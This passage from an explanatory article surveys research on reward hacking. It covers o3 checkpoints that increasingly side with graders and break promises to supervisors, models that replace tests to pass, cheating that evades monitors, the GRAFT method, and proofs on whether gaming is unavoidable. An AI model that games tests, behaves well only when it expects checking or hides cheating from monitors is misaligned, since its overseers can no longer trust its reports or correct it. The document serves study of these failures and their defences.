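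They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another without mentioning a grader, the gaps changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents.

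Preferences about code style are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. One set of documents said that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said that graders reward honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

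| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents praising task completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while documents saying that graders reward honesty made it mostly honest. It had apparently been acting as though finishing the task was what counted. In a second task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

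Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. On the list-comprehension test, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a system to behave well because it expects a grader to look, a tendency that Pope's argument leaves out. They don't show how common this tendency is in released models. The o3 checkpoints came from a single run without safety training, and the honesty experiments compared only two of them. The documents may also have favoured one party in ways that nobody noticed, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had read. Meinke, who worked on the study, makes the broader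 claim that models are now generally reward-seeking. Meinke cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case where the pursuit of a high score carried over to new behaviour, since training had surely never rewarded the attack itself.

A reward-seeking model may behave well when it believes a monitor is watching, so a check can deter misbehaviour even when it is kept out of the reward. But the check then measures only how the model behaves when it expects to be checked. Asking the model to explain itself may not reveal whether it expected a check, because models can act on beliefs about graders without stating them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

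Researchers still lack a standard way to trace such a tendency to its cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Using a monitor to decide where learning goes

A monitor that plays no part in training also can't stop a model from learning to cheat. But if the reward penalizes what the monitor flags, the model can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, warns that a monitor that works early in training may miss reward hacking later on. It presents GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor during training without letting it change the reward.

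*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT in full. GRAFT adds two groups of new neurons to a trained model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. After training, developers keep one group and delete the other. During training the model uses both groups, and its attempts earn reward as usual, even when they cheat. When the monitor flags an attempt, the resulting update changes only the removable group. Other attempts update both groups. The model also practises with the removable group switched off, ideally on tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that it still works after the deletion.

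The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, and to return both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by switching to an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test, but no cases of the other two cheats. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that made it cheat in 4.7% of attempts, so that reinforcement learning would find the exploits more consistently.

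Without a countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it never replaced the test but removed the number rule in about 26% of attempts. Because the monitor flagged nothing, a developer who relied on it might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but once the researchers deleted the removable neurons, it cheated in almost none. Its solve rate on a cheat-proof version of the puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting neurons was not enough by itself, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion when the researchers ignored the monitor and let every attempt update both groups.

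GRAFT probably worked here because flagged cheating still earned the reward. A model that can already collect the reward by replacing the test gains little from a second way to cheat. Exploits spread slowly for the same reason when honest work usually succeeds. The unflagged kinds of cheating never became common, so the permanent neurons had little chance to learn them.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, it answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor flagged three such words but not "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Discarding flagged attempts changes no scores, but across the six environments it had much the same effect as penalizing them, because undetected cheating was then the best-rewarded behaviour left to learn from.

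GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected cheating in these environments. In some of them, the model cheated undetected throughout training, yet deleting the removable neurons suppressed that cheating too. The researchers suggest those neurons had learned something general about cheating, but say their evidence is limited. The toy experiments did not keep the monitor entirely out of the reward. When the model practised with the removable neurons switched off, the researchers penalized flagged attempts, although on far fewer samples than in ordinary penalty training.

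A third experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded work by coding agents, half of which involved cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, the GRAFT version cheated in none of 99 tasks, while a version trained only on honest examples cheated in roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

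Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often this happens in commercial training. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules with simple blind spots, whereas companies would probably use language models. GRAFT often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did, and if a model cheats in every attempt, the permanent neurons have no honest attempts to learn from. Without practice in the final configuration, performance fell nearly to zero in two of the six toy environments.

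GRAFT fails if what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating does not extend to undetected cheating. The monitor used in training can't reveal this failure, because it still misses the same cases after training, so developers would need a second check that misses different cases. If they then adjusted the training until a model passed the second check, they would begin selecting for cheating that the second check misses too.

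## What the proofs that gaming is unavoidable assume

A second check has its own gaps, and a third would too. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that gaming is unavoidable for imperfect safeguards in general, without relying on fuzzing. If they succeeded, it would hardly matter how closely safeguards resemble programs. But "unavoidable" means something different in each proof, and most of the proofs address only one or two of the four steps: a flaw exists, the search reaches it, the search keeps it, and nobody repairs it in time.

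### Proxies that never rank two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The two are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies of different true value.

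For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that awards 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies hardly exist if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Unless the true reward gives all policies the same value, an unhackable proxy must then either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic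 ones.

To see why, suppose that policies A, B and C have the values below, and that a fourth policy mixes A and C by choosing one of them at random at the start of each task.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| A with probability 0.6, C with probability 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it scores the mixture above B, which has the higher true value. The same happens for any mixture that uses C between a third and half of the time. The only way to avoid this error is to give C a proxy value of exactly 2.

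Yet C is the best policy on both measures, and ordinary optimization would find it. Under the simplified update rule used earlier, which multiplies each policy's probability by e^(β*r*), the true value never falls in this example, so this kind of training would never hack the proxy even though it is hackable. If A, B and C start out equally likely, one update with β = 1 raises the true value from 1 to 1.80.

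The theorem therefore establishes only that a misranked pair exists. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path a search takes, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs that a search is unlikely to encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and receive no reward for it, but this is no cause for concern.

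For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues' proof of this result required only that two policies differ in their visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. With only two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally, so no such proxy exists.

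Computers store parameters with limited precision, so any real network can represent only finitely many policies, and the existence theorem strictly applies to it. But the theorem is little help in practice, because its proof starts from the true reward and alters it until two policies of unequal value tie, and a designer can't do that without knowing the true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable.

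*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to systems that plan with a learned model of their environment. It also limits the size of the misranking. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the system plans about *h* steps ahead, and the model's probabilities for what follows any one action are wrong by at most δ. Then no two policies are misranked by more than

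*h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

on both the real and the modelled value. With δ at 1%, this is 0.83 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step horizon, but about 50 out of 100 for a hundred-step horizon. In the example with policies A, B and C, the largest misranking on both scales is 0.2, which is the mixture in the table. A flaw can be certain to exist and still do little damage.

### Too little effort on what nobody measures

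*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from two results in economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort toward the ones that are easier to measure. Baker showed in 1992 that incentives distort behaviour when the performance measure tracks the employer's goal imperfectly.

In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system's work has *N* qualities, of which the grader measures only *K*. The system divides a limited amount of effort among them. The designers give quality *i* a weight of *wᵢ*, but the system behaves as if the weight were

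λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)*wᵢ* for an unmeasured one

Here *rᵢ* is the grader's weight, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the grader drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality and usually puts in less, and that it always delivers less total value than it could.

Suppose there are ten equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The grader measures five, all the weights are 1, and λ is 0.5. The best division gives each quality 10% of the effort. The system instead gives 16% to each measured quality and 4% to each unmeasured one, and loses about 5% of the attainable value.

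This is a much weaker form of gaming than one in which the true score falls during training. The theorem compares the system with an ideal one, so a system could improve at all ten qualities and still count as gaming the grader. The result depends heavily on the assumption that λ is above zero, which builds the grader's influence into the system's aims. The proof also fixes in advance which qualities the grader checks. If the grader instead checked a few at random, with probabilities that match their importance, every quality would carry its proper weight on average and the distortion would disappear. But this would require knowing all the qualities and being able to measure each one.

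Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities to check and 50 tools create at least 1,275. Evaluators who can run three checks per tool might cover all 15 qualities with 5 tools, but only 12% with 50.

They conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from a falling share of measured qualities alone. In the ten-quality example, measuring one quality instead of five reduces the loss from 5.1% to 3.5%, because the system now treats nine of the ten alike. The loss rises to 29% if the grader moves the weight of all five onto that one quality. The loss therefore depends on both how much the grader misses and how strongly it rewards what it measures.

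### Rare bad states that no sample contains

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as people and AI systems exchanging messages until, with high probability, their estimates of how good the outcomes are differ by at most ε. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), proves that with *M* objectives and *N* participants, the number of bits they must exchange can grow at least in proportion to *MN*² log(1/ε). The bound holds for specially constructed objectives and beliefs, so typical cases may be easier, and it measures the communication needed to agree rather than the amount of gaming.

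The later version also calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" when there are very many possible states and only finitely many samples, because the samples under-represent rare states with high losses. The formula for a fuzzer's chance of missing a bug also gives the chance that a state is never sampled. If people judge 100,000 random samples from a million equally likely states, each state has about a 90.5% chance of never appearing. If 1,000 of those states are dangerous, about 905 of them will be missing from the data.

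A learned grader may judge a missing state correctly from similar cases, so a missing state isn't necessarily a flaw. Even if the grader misjudges the state, gaming occurs only if training reaches it and earns more reward there. The argument therefore supports the first step, that some states will be missing, but doesn't settle the others. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of covering everything evenly. If developers knew that the dangerous states lay among 10,000 particular ones and drew half of their samples from those, only about 7 of the 1,000 would be missing.

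### How the true score changes as selection strengthens

Khalaf and colleagues come closer to modelling an actual search. They prove that, for best-of-*n* sampling and similar methods, the average true score has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. The score may therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows for selection that never does any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple case. If a proxy equals the true score plus a constant, it ranks every option correctly even though all its values are wrong, so stronger selection can't lower the true score on average.

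The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it places no condition on the true score except that it is bounded and never negative. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, and sort them by proxy score. The bottom 80% are wrong and the next 19% are right. The top 1% are wrong except for the very best 0.01%, which are right. Best-of-*n* then gives these results:

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Chance that the selected answer is right |
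|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 15 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |

The curve turns twice, but for best-of-*n* the conclusion does hold if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Developers can't assume this, so they can't infer from one observed peak what much stronger selection would do. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, is designed to stop at the peak, but finding the peak requires some measurements of the true score.

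Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular search finds. A small change in behaviour can be enough for gaming if an exploit lies close to the starting point, and a large change may do no harm if the grader judges the new behaviour accurately. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

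### Rare answers with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of a KL penalty can depend on how quickly errors in the proxy become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

Their proof constructs a policy that exploits heavy tails. Choose a large *t*, and make answers with errors above *t* more common until they form a share 10/*t* of all answers. Each such answer carries an error of at least *t*, so the average score rises by about 10 or more, however large *t* is. The KL divergence depends on how rare these answers were to begin with:

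| *t* | New share of answers with errors above *t* | KL if the original chance was *t*⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy keeps its higher score while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The true value stays close to that of the original model because almost all the answers are the same. With a light tail, the same rise in score always requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

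The heavy-tail result is also an existence result. In the first row, the exploited answers originally had a probability of one in a billion, so they would probably never occur in a training run. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement.

They also tested two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

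The measured falls in true score under optimization suggest that light tails alone are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues attribute those falls to errors that depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers of middling value have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so strong enough selection brings the average true value back to where it started.

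Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce a different error. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Guarantees close to a reference policy

A proxy that is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense can still be useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy gives it a lower true reward than a base policy, such as the system before training. The proxy must have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward on the actions the base policy takes. Developers can estimate *r* by having people judge samples of those actions.

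Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the improvement. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let *m* be the new policy's average proxy reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ *r* *m* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *m*²)

χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour, where r is how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation divided by how often the reference policy does.

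If *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 1, a policy with χ² = 1.5 is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.38. This lower bound falls to zero when χ² is about 2.8. At χ² = 5 it is −0.4, so the policy might be worse than the reference. An exploit that grows from one action in 1,000 to one in ten brings χ² to about 9.8 by itself.

χ² increases much more than KL when rare behaviour becomes common. The heavy-tailed policy with *t* = 1,000 has a KL of only 0.15, but its χ² is about 100,000. A limit on χ² would have excluded it.

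The guarantee does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward of such actions could be arbitrarily low without affecting the correlation. A language model gives almost every text some small probability, but a new exploit may be so rare at first that learning it pushes χ² past any reasonable limit. Learning a new and useful skill can do the same, so developers who want large improvements soon leave the range where the guarantee applies.

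### A guarantee that includes repair

All these results, whether or not they find gaming unavoidable, assume that the grader stays fixed while the system optimizes against it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead describes a method that lets people correct the reward between rounds of training. For example, a designer might reward self-driving cars for high average speed, and the cars might learn to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the road moves faster. People compare this behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then learns a correction to add to the original reward, mainly lowering it where it was too high, and trains the policy again.

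For a version of this method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret (the true reward lost by not using the best policy) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero, though individual policies may still exploit the reward along the way. In their experiments, the method matched or beat the alternatives on reward-hacking benchmarks with substantially fewer human comparisons.

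The proof requires a small, fully listed set of states and actions, and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. People must also choose according to the formula used to train reward models, so they may make random mistakes but not consistent ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover exploits that reliably fool people or that depend on a feature nobody listed.

The impossibility proofs don't rule out repair under such conditions. They also don't show how long a search would take to find a flaw, which fuzzing experiments can measure.

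| Result | Main step addressed | Limits the harm? | Models a search? | Allows retraining of the grader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, impossibility | A flaw exists | No | No | No |
| Wang and Huang | The search keeps it | No | Only its end point | No |
| Nayebi, rare states | A flaw exists | No | No | No |
| Khalaf and colleagues | The search keeps it | No | Yes, selection among samples | No |
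| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails | A flaw exists | No | Only in a version that selects high scores | No |
| Liu and colleagues | The search keeps it | Yes, near the reference policy | No | No |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Repair | Yes, on average over many rounds | Yes, an idealized one | Yes |
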